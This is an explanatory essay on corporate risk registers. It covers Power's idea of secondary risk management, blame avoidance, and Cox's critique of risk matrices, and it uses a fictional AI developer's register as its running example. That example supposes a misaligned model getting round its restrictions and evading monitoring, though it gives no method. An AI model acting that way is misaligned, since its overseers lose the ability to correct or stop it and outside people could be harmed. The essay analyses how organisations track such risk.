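# Secondary risk management and why corporate risk registers favour defensible, quantifiable risks

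## What a risk register records

A risk register is an organisation's list of risks, usually with a score, an owner and a planned response for each. Universities, hospitals, government departments and companies keep them, often as spreadsheets, and staff revise the entries through the year. In larger organisations the register is the basic record of enterprise risk management (ERM), which means managing all of an organisation's risks through one system.

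Risk management of this kind spread quickly from the mid-1990s and soon drew critics. The best known is Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) argued that the professions, insurers and government bodies that manage risks for others were increasingly managing risks to themselves. If this habit extends to risk registers, the registers would probably fill with risks that staff can count and show they have dealt with, while diffuse and catastrophic risks drop out. AI developers are a hard test of this idea because several have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

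### Who writes it and who reads it

Many people contribute to a risk register. The University of Dundee's *Risk register template and guidance* advises against leaving the job to one person, and the University of Sheffield's *Risk Management Manual* (2022) suggests a workshop in which a department's senior staff go through their objectives and ask what might prevent them from being met. Power pointed out in *The everyday life of risk management* that many of the people involved have no formal role in risk management. They produce the organisation's facts about risk as they fill in spreadsheets and related documents.

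Dundee and Sheffield both tell staff to start from objectives, and Dundee suggests looking for key performance indicators that are at risk. Sheffield also lists areas it expects to see in faculty and department registers, most paired with a measure, such as student recruitment against target, the PhD submission rate or the gender pay gap. Neither guide forbids recording a risk unrelated to any objective or indicator, but neither has an obvious step at which staff would add one.

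Some entries then move up to higher-level registers. At Sheffield, departmental and faculty registers sit beneath a corporate register that usually holds fewer than 15 risks. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describe a similar process in companies and federal agencies. Risk officers merge similar entries, make the scores comparable and decide which risks to promote to the next level. The board therefore sees only the risks selected at each level below it.

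The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (updated in 2025), sets out who does what with the recorded risks. Managers own the risks and manage them day to day. Specialist staff, such as a compliance team, monitor how well they do it, and internal auditors independently assess the whole arrangement. The board decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take, with an audit committee to challenge it.

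Regulators also shape the register, though less directly. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, requires each of them to run comprehensive risk management, and the University of Sheffield writes that its processes exist partly "to ensure demonstrability of practices". So from the start, a register is meant both to help managers decide what to do and to show outsiders that the organisation is managing its risks.

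### The columns and the scores

Most guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a register's columns follow from that definition. The description column records what might happen, and the cause and consequence are listed separately because people easily confuse the three. The University of Dundee uses a formula to distinguish them: a risk of X, as a result of Y, results in Z.

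The register then records estimates of the risk's likelihood and impact, which many organisations score from 1 to 5. The scale below is an extract from the University of Cambridge's *Risk Scoring Guidance* (2019), which also has impact headings for compliance, service delivery and people.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial impact (share of operating budget) | Safety impact | Reputational impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
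| 1 | Less than 10% | Under 0.5% | Insignificant injury | Insignificant damage |
| 2 | 10–24% | 0.5–1% | Minor injury | Minor or very short-term |
| 3 | 25–49% | 1–2% | Moderate injury | Moderate, or short to medium-term |
| 4 | 50–74% | 2–10% | Major injury, with a hospital stay | Major, or medium to long-term |
| 5 | More than 75% | Over 10% | Fatal injury | Substantial or sustained |

When a risk scores differently under different headings, Sheffield uses the highest score. Staff then multiply likelihood by impact, which gives a number between 1 and 25, and place the risk on a risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by the two scores. The University of Cambridge colours its grid green for risks under control, amber for those that need close monitoring and red for those that need active management. Its *Risk management documentation* calls the scores "indicative", so they are not meant as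 measurements.

Many registers score each risk twice. The inherent score describes the risk if the organisation did nothing about it, and the residual score takes existing controls into account. (The University of Manchester's *Recording and scoring of risks* uses the terms "raw" and "net".) Sheffield gives an example on its own grid, which has four levels with names instead of numbers. A department worries that poor service to students will damage its reputation and future recruitment. Without controls, likelihood and impact are both rated high. But the department already trains its support staff, has a clear complaints procedure and runs a committee where students raise concerns, and these controls reduce both ratings to medium. A planned system for tracking enquiries does not count until it is working.

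To give a risk an inherent score, staff have to imagine an organisation that takes no precautions, which Sheffield concedes people find difficult. Quinn and colleagues mostly avoid inherent scores and prefer to record the "current" risk, since nearly every organisation has already taken some steps.

The last columns record an owner, who is accountable for the risk, and a response. Sheffield's manual lists four responses: terminate the risk by giving up the activity, transfer it to someone else, treat it by taking action, or tolerate it.

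Here is a four-line register for a fictional AI developer. The company uses Cambridge's scale and estimates likelihood over the coming year. Each score lists likelihood first, then impact.

| Risk and cause | Consequence | Inherent score | Existing controls | Residual score | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: an employee gives a password to someone posing as a colleague | An intruder copies customer data | 5 × 4 = 20 | Security keys, staff training, limits on what each account can open | 3 × 3 = 9 | Head of security | Treat: run a mock attack every quarter |
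| Data-protection fine: training data contains personal details the company had no right to use | A regulator penalises the company | 3 × 4 = 12 | Legal review of new datasets | 2 × 4 = 8 | General counsel | Treat: audit the older datasets |
| Staff turnover: competitors offer researchers more money | Projects stall | 5 × 3 = 15 | Yearly pay review | 4 × 3 = 12 | Head of personnel | Tolerate: look again in six months |
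| Loss of control: a misaligned model gets round its restrictions | Staff cannot stop the model, and people outside the company come to harm | 2 × 5 = 10 | Tests before release, monitoring, limits on the model's access | 1 × 5 = 5 | Head of safety | Treat: extend monitoring to internal use |

Suppose the company's lawyers put the chance of the fine at 30%, which falls in band 3, and expect it to cost about 4% of the operating budget, which falls in band 4. Multiplying the two bands gives a score of 12. Legal review lowers the chance to perhaps 15%, or band 2, but doesn't change the size of the fine, so the residual score is 8. If the company sorts its list by residual score, staff turnover comes first and loss of control last.

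In the fourth line, "misalignment" means that an AI system acts against the goals or values of its designers or users, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but a misaligned system is still under control if its operators can switch it off at will.

### Primary and secondary risk

Primary risk is the risk of the harm itself, while secondary risk is the danger that a person or organisation will face blame, penalties or lost reputation if the harm occurs. A doctor might order a brain scan for a patient with a headache because she suspects a bleed, in which case she is acting on the primary risk. Or she might think a bleed so unlikely that the scan has no medical point, but order it anyway because being wrong could lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or damage to her reputation. She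 is then acting on the secondary risk.

Doctors call the second kind of scan defensive medicine. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* defines this as a departure from a doctor's usual behaviour, or from good practice, to prevent complaints or criticism. In *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, a survey of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, about 80% said they had ordered unnecessary investigations.

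Power drew the distinction from auditing. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts contain a serious misstatement, and the secondary risk is the loss of money and reputation that the auditor would suffer for missing it. Secondary risk management is the effort to guard against that loss. Power thought this effort was rational for an individual teacher, lawyer or doctor, but became a problem when everyone did it.

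A reader can't tell from a register entry which motive lay behind it, just as they can't tell from a patient's record why a scan was ordered. In the invented example, loss of control is plainly a primary risk, since strangers may get hurt. The data-protection fine is a secondary risk, because the entry records what a regulator might do to the company over the primary harm, the misuse of people's personal details. Phishing is a mixture of the two. Staff turnover fits the distinction less well, because the harm falls on the company itself and may be nobody's fault.

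The scoring also mixes harm with blame. Cambridge's scale includes compliance and reputation alongside safety, so a risk can score 4 or 5 for embarrassment alone. Quinn and colleagues tell organisations to count lost customers and contractual penalties towards the impact of an event, and warn that leaving them out would understate the total. This is sensible, but it means that readers cannot tell from a high score alone whether the company fears the harm or the blame. Power accepts that the two may be the same for a firm whose main asset is its reputation, but thinks the distinction still matters for the individuals inside it.

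### Four documents that are easy to confuse

Outsiders seldom see a company's internal risk register. They see other documents that list risks, and the same risk can look quite different in each.

British law requires all but small companies to describe their principal risks in an annual report. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* defines a principal risk for public bodies as a risk, or a combination of risks, that can "seriously affect the performance or reputation of the organisation". The same definition would work for companies. The board chooses a short list, and the report gives each risk a few paragraphs written for shareholders.

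A prospectus, the document a company issues when it offers shares to the public, contains a long section of risk factors. The company includes a risk if it is material, meaning that it matters enough to investors for the company to report it. Lawyers draft the section with future lawsuits in mind, since an investor who loses money will struggle to complain about a danger the prospectus described. The section doesn't score the risks or name an owner for each. Companies listed in the United States keep publishing risk factors in their regular filings, so an American annual report can read much like a prospectus.

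A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches set levels of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. A safety framework would not normally cover phishing emails to staff or the loss of researchers to competitors.

A company could treat the same risk differently in four documents and be accurate in all of them. In the fourth line of the invented internal register, loss of control has a residual score of 5 and belongs to the head of safety. The company might leave this risk out of its annual report as too remote, but warn in its prospectus that its models could behave unexpectedly and that this could harm its business. In its safety framework, it might name the capability that would make the danger real and commit to extra safeguards before release.

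This limits what outsiders can infer. A risk missing from an annual report may still have an owner and a budget in the register, while one described at length in a prospectus may have neither. Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping the register private. Quinn and colleagues note that executives must weigh informing investors and regulators against protecting sensitive information from competitors and attackers. Some public bodies, including universities and hospitals, release theirs, so researchers can study those registers directly. For companies, most of the evidence is indirect and comes from annual reports, prospectuses and safety frameworks.

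### The question

A risk is defensible if the organisation could show after a disaster that it had taken the steps people expected of it. It is quantifiable if someone can use past cases or prices to put a number on it. Phishing is both, because there are standard precautions and the organisation can count how many staff fall for a mock attack. Loss of control has no comparable record of past cases from which to estimate a yearly rate, and experts disagree about what precautions would be adequate.

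Defensible risks also tend to be quantifiable. Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative analysis where the data allow it, and say it may provide "defensible prioritization and treatment evidence" for executives to examine later. It is reasonable to want evidence that will stand up to scrutiny, and they accept that numbers are not always available. Still, a manager who expects scrutiny might come to prefer the risks that have numbers.

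It is unclear whether registers favour defensible, quantifiable risks over diffuse, catastrophic ones, and if they do, why. Power's explanation would be fear of blame. Another is that the scoring method filters out diffuse risks even when nobody is being defensive. A third is that registers are working as they should, because a company's register is supposed to be about the company. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people fear blame, the remedy is to change what happens to them after a failure. If the scoring method is at fault, the remedy is a better scale. If registers are narrow for good reason, the job of watching for catastrophe belongs to somebody else.

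## The view that fear of blame reshapes risk management

Several of the people who developed this view were colleagues at the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation at the London School of Economics. They wrote mainly about auditors, regulators and government departments, and seldom about risk registers specifically. They explain in detail how blame changes the way people handle risk, but mostly leave readers to infer how it affects what staff write in a register.

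### How auditors came to worry about themselves

Shortly before his 2004 lecture, Power sorted through twenty years of accountancy magazines and noticed that risk management appeared regularly only from about the mid-1990s. By the end of that decade, the magazines were publishing more and more about risks to the partners of accountancy firms. Power said that this was not a formal content analysis and called his observations "impressionistic".

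His better evidence came from how auditors define their own work. The idea of "audit risk" dates from the 1980s and at first covered only the ways a serious misstatement could reach the published accounts. It depended on how prone the client's business was to accounting errors, whether the client's own controls would miss them, and whether the auditor had made a mistake, such as checking an unrepresentative sample. Audit risk gradually came to include the secondary risk to the auditor, which even a client with accurate accounts can pose.

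Power saw the same concern in the attention audit firms were giving to choosing clients. An auditor that turns away a troubled company makes itself safer but does nothing for that company's shareholders. Because auditors hold a monopoly on this work, Power thought everyone else would be affected if auditors became preoccupied with themselves.

Power dated the wider change to two events in 1995. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed after one trader hid enormous losses, which drew attention to internal control (the checks an organisation runs on its own staff and processes). Then Shell tried to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy, at sea. By the calculations of the time, this was the least environmentally harmful option, but campaigners organised boycotts of Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. Managers elsewhere could conclude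 that handling the primary risk correctly would not protect them.

Over the next few years formal risk management spread from companies to schools, universities, hospitals and charities. Many of them followed the Turnbull report, British guidance on internal control written for companies. Government departments took up similar ideas after crises such as BSE ("mad cow disease") and failures at the passport office. Power noticed that people tended to respond to any kind of failure by adding controls and reports. For example, after the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered many of his patients, people treated the murders as a problem with how the authorities registered and monitored doctors.

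Power didn't accept the simpler explanation that the world had become more dangerous. He thought that people in rich countries were much safer from natural dangers than before, and that although progress had created new risks, the public now expected organisations to control far more. He granted that risk management had real benefits, especially for banks, but objected to how much of it had become defensive.

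### From hindsight to paperwork

Doctors, accountants and other professionals have to make judgements that can be reasonable at the time and still turn out wrong. Power's explanation starts from the fact that other people judge those decisions once they know the outcome. Regulators can try to soften this by announcing in advance that some failures are inevitable, but he doubted that it would help much. A statistician might consider the occasional collapse of a life insurer tolerable, but the severe difficulty that the British insurer Equitable Life got into in 2000 was a catastrophe for its policyholders.

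An internal control system makes particular people responsible for each category of risk, so there is someone to blame when something goes wrong. The owner column of a risk register lists these people.

The owner then needs to show that they did their job. It is hard to prove that a control works, especially against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Power pointed out that auditors had long been reluctant to vouch publicly that a company's controls were effective, and tended to give opinions on management processes instead. So the safest evidence to keep is a record of the process, such as minutes and completed forms.

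As the process becomes more detailed, staff have more ways to fall short of it. They begin to worry about being seen not to comply, a separate danger from the harm the process is meant to prevent. Dealing with this worry takes time, some of which they would otherwise have spent preventing the harm. Power believed that people also absorb the system's way of thinking and come to see their organisation mainly in those terms.

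Suppose the head of safety at the fictional AI developer has one free day a week. She could spend it looking for unfamiliar ways a model might evade its monitoring, though most weeks she would find nothing, or she could update the records of last quarter's tests. If a model later escapes control, investigators will ask to see the records, and nobody will give her much credit for the searches that found nothing.

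A manager who prioritises record-keeping need not be timid. Michael Power distinguished defensiveness from risk aversion, and a company could take very large risks while keeping impeccable records of how it decided to take them.

His own examples are mostly small. University staff were writing blander references for their students, so employers had begun to hire consultants to check applicants. Under new money-laundering rules, the press expected accountants and lawyers to protect themselves by sending the authorities a wave of reports. Frances Cairncross described a dispute over winter swimming on Hampstead Heath in London in the 2004 *Regulatory Creep* issue of *Risk&Regulation*, a magazine from Power's research centre. The Corporation of London, which runs the ponds, told swimmers to stay out when there was ice on the water. It cited legal advice that the safety regulator might prosecute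 if a lifeguard drowned while rescuing someone. The ban also protected lifeguards, so it wasn't purely defensive.

Cairncross noted that British courts were fairly tough on compensation claims. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had just rejected a claim from a young man seriously injured diving into a lake on public land. Fear of the law could apparently grow even when judges did little to encourage it. In the same issue's editorial, Power and his co-director Bridget Hutter wrote that actual litigation probably mattered little, because insurers and departments within an organisation may have their own reasons to play up the danger. Power therefore doubted that reforming liability law alone would do much.

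Power didn't blame individuals. A lecturer who writes a candid reference for a weak student risks a complaint, while the benefit goes to an employer the lecturer will never meet. It is therefore sensible for each lecturer to write a bland reference, but once most do, references are nearly useless to everyone. One lecturer can't fix this by being candid. Power thought that companies and professional bodies were in much the same position, and that none of them could rationally change course alone. The rules behind the problem are also hard to criticise, because each is reasonable on its own.

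### Why the list keeps growing

Auditors set aside items that are not material, which traditionally meant small sums of money. Power argued that reputation "turns the concept of materiality upside down", because a minor fine from a regulator can have large consequences if the media take it up. Andersen, one of the world's biggest accountancy firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Power took this to show that a few employees can bring down a whole organisation if outsiders treat their conduct as a sign of its culture.

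An organisation can't tell in advance which small events will grow, because that depends largely on people outside it. It therefore can never safely stop adding risks to its list. In *Risky business*, a short article for accountants, Power called this an "endless quest for knowing the unknowable".

The University of Cambridge's scoring scale shows how this could work in a register. A fine of 0.3% of the operating budget scores 1 for financial impact, but staff might score it 4 for reputation if they expect news coverage to last for months. The University of Sheffield uses the highest score as the overall impact score. Under that rule, the fine would have the same impact score as a major injury.

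Power feared that as risk categories multiplied, people would lose their sense of which risks were large. He and Hutter added that an organisation can make itself safer by passing a risk to the public, who cannot pass it on.

### The audit trail and the financial crisis

After the financial crisis, Power made a harsher case, aimed specifically at enterprise risk management. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argued that an "intellectual failure" was at the heart of the crisis, and that part of this failure was a poor understanding of "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear. In the standard design, an organisation sets its appetite, staff monitor the risks, and someone steps in when a risk exceeds its limit. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review of Power's paper, compares this design to a thermostat. Power thought the design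 itself was at fault, whereas people usually blame the failure of such a system on how it was run.

Power objected partly to what he called the "logic of the audit trail". The standard design came out of accounting, so people who implement it tend to add detailed controls that leave documents behind. Producing the documents is hard work, but Power thought it was also comfortable, and he described the arrangement as "a defence against anxiety". Imagining how things might go badly wrong is uncomfortable and may leave nothing to file. This adds a motive to his 2004 argument, in which staff keep records because they fear other people's judgement. If the records also reassure the staff, they would keep them even where nobody was ever punished.

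Power also criticised ERM for preserving boundaries it should have challenged. ERM's advocates want organisations to "embed" risk management by writing it into job descriptions and making senior managers responsible for it. Power worried that this does little to reveal the connections between organisations.

Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of bond. Each records in its risk register the chance that the price will fall, and decides to sell if its losses reach a certain limit. Then one bank gets into trouble and sells its bonds. The price drops, a second bank reaches its limit and sells, and the price drops further. Each register could be accurate about its own bank and still leave out the most important risk, which is that all the banks sell at once, partly because of the limits they set.

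Power presented the 2009 paper as an essay and wrote it after the 2008 crisis, so the crisis can't count as a successful test of his argument. Still, the point about boundaries doesn't depend on the crisis and would apply to any danger that arises from what several organisations do together.

### Risk colonisation

Rothstein (2006), in *Colonised by Risk*, distinguished societal risks, which are threats to the public such as unsafe food, from institutional risks, which are threats to the bodies that regulate those dangers or to their rules. For example, a regulator faces an institutional risk if it might be sued or lose its reputation. The distinction is close to the one between primary and secondary risk, except that anyone, including a doctor or an auditor, can face a secondary risk.

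Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell used the term "risk colonisation" for the process by which managing institutional risk comes to shape how regulators deal with societal risk. They set out the full theory in *A theory of risk colonisation* (2006), whose subtitle describes the logic as "spiralling".

The spiral begins because regulation sometimes fails. Regulators have limited money and incomplete knowledge, and some of the firms they regulate don't comply. When nobody is watching the regulator closely, a failure can go unnoticed until it is too late, as happened when British authorities failed to enforce BSE controls in abattoirs in the early 1990s. Closer scrutiny makes such failures easier to notice. It also requires regulators to record failures, anticipate possible ones and define new categories of failure, and each new category gives them another way to fail. Rothstein concluded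 that "better regulation" was, paradoxically, itself a source of risk, although the abattoir case is still a good reason for scrutiny.

Regulators can protect themselves by describing their work in terms of risk. A regulator that promises safe food has failed as soon as somebody falls ill. If it promises only to keep the probability of illness low, it has acknowledged in advance that some people will fall ill, and it can defend itself when they do. This is a fairly honest way to talk about food, but officials find it so useful that they extend it to matters that people hadn't usually thought of as risks. Rothstein's examples are offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare. Treating these as risks to manage creates more assessments that officials can get wrong and more failures they have to explain.

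Rothstein mainly describes what happens inside the regulator, while Power connects this to the organisations it regulates. Some regulators inspect a firm less if they think its internal controls are good, which gives the firm a reason to present its controls in a form the regulator will recognise. Power thought the regulator and the firm could come to resemble each other as a result.

Together, these accounts suggest a larger loop. A regulator worried about blame asks firms for evidence. Firms worried about the regulator produce it, and the regulator keeps it to show that it was paying attention. The last step is an inference, but the loop would fit the English universities. Their regulator requires comprehensive risk management, and at least one university says it wants to be able to demonstrate its practices.

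### Three ways to avoid blame

Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, wrote in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (2002), "Anthropologists say there is no such thing as a blame-free risk". In *The Blame Game* (2010), he sorted officials' methods for avoiding blame into three groups. Officials can change how an event looks, for example by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can change the structure of the organisation so that someone else is responsible. Or they can adopt routines that leave little to individual judgement, so that if something goes wrong everyone has followed the rules.

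*Blame Avoidance in Government Communication* (Hansson, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as dodging a journalist's question or giving a suitable scapegoat a task that may cause offence.

The table below applies each method to the fictional AI developer. These invented entries could replace the loss-of-control line in its original register.

| Method | New entry | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
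| Presentation | Reports of unexpected model behaviour damage public trust | A prepared statement and media training | Head of communications |
| Structure | An outside testing firm fails to detect unsafe behaviour | A contract that makes the firm liable for missed problems | The testing firm |
| Routine | Staff release a model before completing the safety checklist | Two signatures on every checklist | Release manager |

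The company could carry out every control in the table and still lose control of a model. All three entries are easier to defend than the original because it is clear what the owner has to do and whether they have done it. They may also be worth having, since an outside testing firm might spot something the company's own staff missed, and a checklist can stop a tired manager from skipping a step.

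Hood made a similar point about government. He thought blame could help establish who was responsible for something. He also thought a reform might both deflect blame and improve the organisation, so asking which it was meant to do could be a false choice. Massey, a professor of politics who reviewed Hood's book, added that fear of blame discourages people from bending safety rules.

Moving responsibility doesn't always move the blame. In a poll Hood cited from Britain's 2000 rail crisis, 80% of people said that Railtrack, the private company in charge of the tracks, should take the blame. But when fuel prices rose that autumn, 63% in another poll blamed the government most, even though world oil prices were rising too.

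Hood's explanation for this effort to avoid blame is that people commonly weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. An official who makes a service slightly better can therefore expect less attention than one who makes it slightly worse. Massey notes that Hood did not explain everything this way, since politicians and senior managers also like to claim credit.

A more serious difficulty is telling when somebody is avoiding blame. Boerbaitz, in a review of *The Blame Game*, pointed out that a researcher must either uncover people's real motives, which is hard, or guess at them from the consequences of their actions. A director who hands a decision to an advisory board may be dodging responsibility or seeking better advice, and the board looks the same to an outsider in both cases.

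Hood and Rothstein (2001) went beyond single cases in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studying how six British systems for regulating risk responded to demands for more openness. Only three had come under substantial pressure, and the organisations in those three responded in various ways. The overall pattern fitted a mixture of two explanations, one in which organisations respond in stages and try above all to prevent blame, and another in which they mostly carry on according to their own internal logic. This moderately supports the idea that blame matters, though from a small number of cases, and suggests that blame only partly explains how organisations respond.

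### From blame to the contents of a register

*Business Risk Management in Government*, Hood and Rothstein's paper on whether government should copy the way companies manage risk, comes closest in this literature to describing a defensive register. Hood and Rothstein warned that public bodies often respond to pressure by adopting whatever procedures are easy to carry out or protect their existing work. Officials could then use the records of a risk assessment to defend having done nothing of substance. They might also pass a risk to another organisation, and it could end up with the politically weakest one instead of the one best able to deal with it. Hood and Rothstein were describing what could happen if departments applied risk management badly, and they thought it could improve public services if applied intelligently.

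The view leads to several expectations about registers, some much better supported than others. The best supported is that registers will leave out risks that extend beyond the organisation. Hood and Rothstein wrote that companies in practice gave little consideration to systemic risk, meaning a risk to a whole industry or set of organisations, such as a general banking collapse. Power's argument about boundaries leads to the same expectation. But neither shows that blame is the cause. A company might leave out systemic risks because it has no power over them or thinks they are somebody else's job.

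If this view is right, registers should also contain a growing share of secondary risks, such as fines, complaints and bad publicity. Power made this claim about risk management as a whole, but it extends easily to registers because they are part of an organisation's internal controls. Huber's study of university registers is directly relevant.

The conclusion that people choose risks because they are easy to defend or count requires more inference. The logic of the audit trail explains why staff would prefer controls that leave records. For this to affect the choice of risks, managers would also have to avoid putting their names to a risk that has no such control. That seems plausible. Numbers would help them for the same reason, because a manager who relied on last year's figures can show where an estimate came from. In an earlier book, Power complained that companies and governments were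 preoccupied with measuring what is measurable, but that complaint was about the culture of performance targets.

The final step, that diffuse catastrophic risks drop out of the register, is almost entirely inference. Whoever owns "loss of control" accepts responsibility for a disaster that no agreed set of precautions would prevent, and the entry proves that the company knew about the danger. Hood mentioned that insurers often want public authorities to withhold information that might look like an admission of fault. A company's lawyers might want to keep a frank entry out of the register for the same reason.

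Blame also requires somebody to assign it. A manager can expect an inquiry after a data breach. She is less likely to be blamed for a disaster that ruins every company in the industry at once or happens twenty years after she retires, and she can't be blamed if nobody is left to hold an inquiry. Secondary risk therefore gives her little reason to prepare for the very worst outcomes.

But fear of blame could equally put a catastrophe on the risk register. Several AI developers have warned publicly about loss of control, so a register that omitted it would look terrible if it happened, and adding a line takes almost no effort. This is closer to Power's prediction of the risk management of *everything*. The register would grow longer and include the catastrophe, but perhaps with a vague control and an owner who has no budget, which someone who only counted entries would miss.

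A risk can also be left out for innocent reasons. Hood and Rothstein mention that the fault tree for the Chernobyl nuclear plant, a diagram of the ways it could fail, omitted the possibility that engineers would deliberately turn off the safety systems. They cite this as a failure to think through how people might behave, and don't suggest that anyone left it out to protect themselves.

Power's claim is about a shift over time, so confirming it requires registers from several years that show entries moving toward risks that are easy to score and defend. The size of the shift probably varies, since Power wrote in *Artefacts of risk management* that staff sometimes resist the demand to make everything auditable and sometimes give in to it. If fear of blame is the cause, entries should change after a scandal or a new demand from a regulator, even when the danger itself and the organisation's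 scoring scale have stayed the same.

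## The view that scoring rules filter out diffuse risks

A register could lose its catastrophic risks even if everyone who worked on it were candid and unafraid. Staff have to fill in the same columns for every risk, and some risks don't fit them. The rest are scored, usually by a method that can give rare disasters low scores.

Most of the support for this explanation comes from critics of risk matrices, who mainly study how a matrix ranks the risks already on it. The idea that some risks never reach the matrix needs a separate argument about what staff have to write down at each step.

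### Getting onto the form

Before staff can score a risk, they have to describe it as an event. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper by three petroleum researchers, describes how oil companies building a register define the "risk events" before they estimate any likelihood or loss. A danger nobody has described therefore never gets a score. People gradually handing so many decisions to AI systems that they can't take them back is harder to describe as an event than drilling a section of a well, because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

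Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts have not anticipated many of the possible catastrophes, and so cannot assign them probabilities. The fictional AI developer's risk register has an entry for loss of control, but that entry is only a heading for many different events.

A named person then has to estimate the likelihood. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who has written several books on measuring risk, points out in *The Limits of Expert Knowledge* that almost all business risk assessments rely on asking a supposed expert for a probability or a score. An expert on phishing can start from past attacks, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an existential catastrophe caused by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past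 events from which to calculate a rate. An expert might therefore decline to give a number out of honesty or out of fear of blame, and we can't tell which from a blank entry.

The owner column in a risk register suits a risk that belongs to one department. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, describe how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs unmanned space missions, lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 to a navigation error. Engineers had supplied figures in feet and pounds when NASA required metric units. Risks like this had built up for years inside separate departments while the risk staff concentrated on quality-control checklists. Loss of control over an AI model could similarly depend on the researchers who train it, the engineers who deploy it and the customers who connect it to other systems. The head of safety can be listed as the risk's owner without having authority over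 all of these people.

The response column is harder to fill in. The University of Sheffield's manual lists four responses. Terminating the risk might mean giving up the company's main business, and an insurer would probably not accept a transfer of the whole loss. Treating the risk requires a method that works, and experts disagree about what works. Tolerating it might be the honest response, but few managers would want to write that down. A manager who can't complete the column may decide that the entry isn't ready and leave it until next year, without meaning to hide anything.

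Finally, the owner has to report progress. Kaplan and Mikes recommend reviewing risks as often as they change, which could mean hourly at an investment bank and about once a year for a spacecraft. But if a company reviews every risk quarterly, the head of security can show after three months that fewer employees fell for a mock attack, while the head of safety may be funding research that takes five years. After two years of quarterly reviews marked "no change", someone tidying the register might reasonably question the purpose of the safety entry.

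All five obstacles are plausible, but these examples don't show how often they remove a risk from a real register. The evidence about scoring is stronger because much of it is mathematical.

### What Cox showed about risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank risks badly even when staff put every risk in the correct cell. He measured the size of a risk by its expected loss, which is frequency multiplied by severity. Sorting frequencies and severities into bands loses information, so a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

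One reason is range compression, where very different risks receive the same rating. In an example from JPT, a matrix's top impact band starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss scores the same as a $50 billion one, which is roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil-well blowout. On the University of Cambridge's likelihood scale, a 9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance both score 1. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest part of the range, which makes the risks there the most uncertain.

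Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can do worse than random guessing. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the conditions:

- The matrix has two levels of frequency and two of severity.
- A hazard is low risk if both are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise.
- Every hazard satisfies the equation frequency = z − severity, where z is a constant, so more severe hazards are always less frequent.

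For example, suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, and z is 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but its actual risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. Every medium hazard on this line has a risk below 0.125, and every low one has a risk above it. Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low hazard was riskier would therefore always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

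A negative correlation between frequency and severity isn't enough to cause this. If z is 1.2, the correlation is still perfect, but the hazards fall only into the medium and high cells, and every high hazard really is larger than the medium ones. The outcome also depends on where the hazards lie relative to the edges of the bands. Cox therefore wrote that matrices "can be" worse than useless when the correlation is negative. In a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), he added that they can be very useful when it is positive. He thought negative correlation might be common, since many organisations face both frequent small losses and rare large ones.

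Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions could transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest, a clear case of range compression. But the infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low, and the researchers found reversals only after they added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that people should keep using matrices, with care. The test may have been too easy, because blood services had already worked to reduce the worst risks and no infection in the data rated high.

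Better colouring wouldn't necessarily give a rare catastrophe a higher rating either. Cox proposed three rules for a sensible matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in likelihood and impact shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of the same size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. Cox proved that in a matrix that follows these rules, the whole lowest-likelihood band must be green, even the cell for the worst possible impact, because the band goes down to zero and so that cell includes catastrophes so improbable that their expected loss is trivial.

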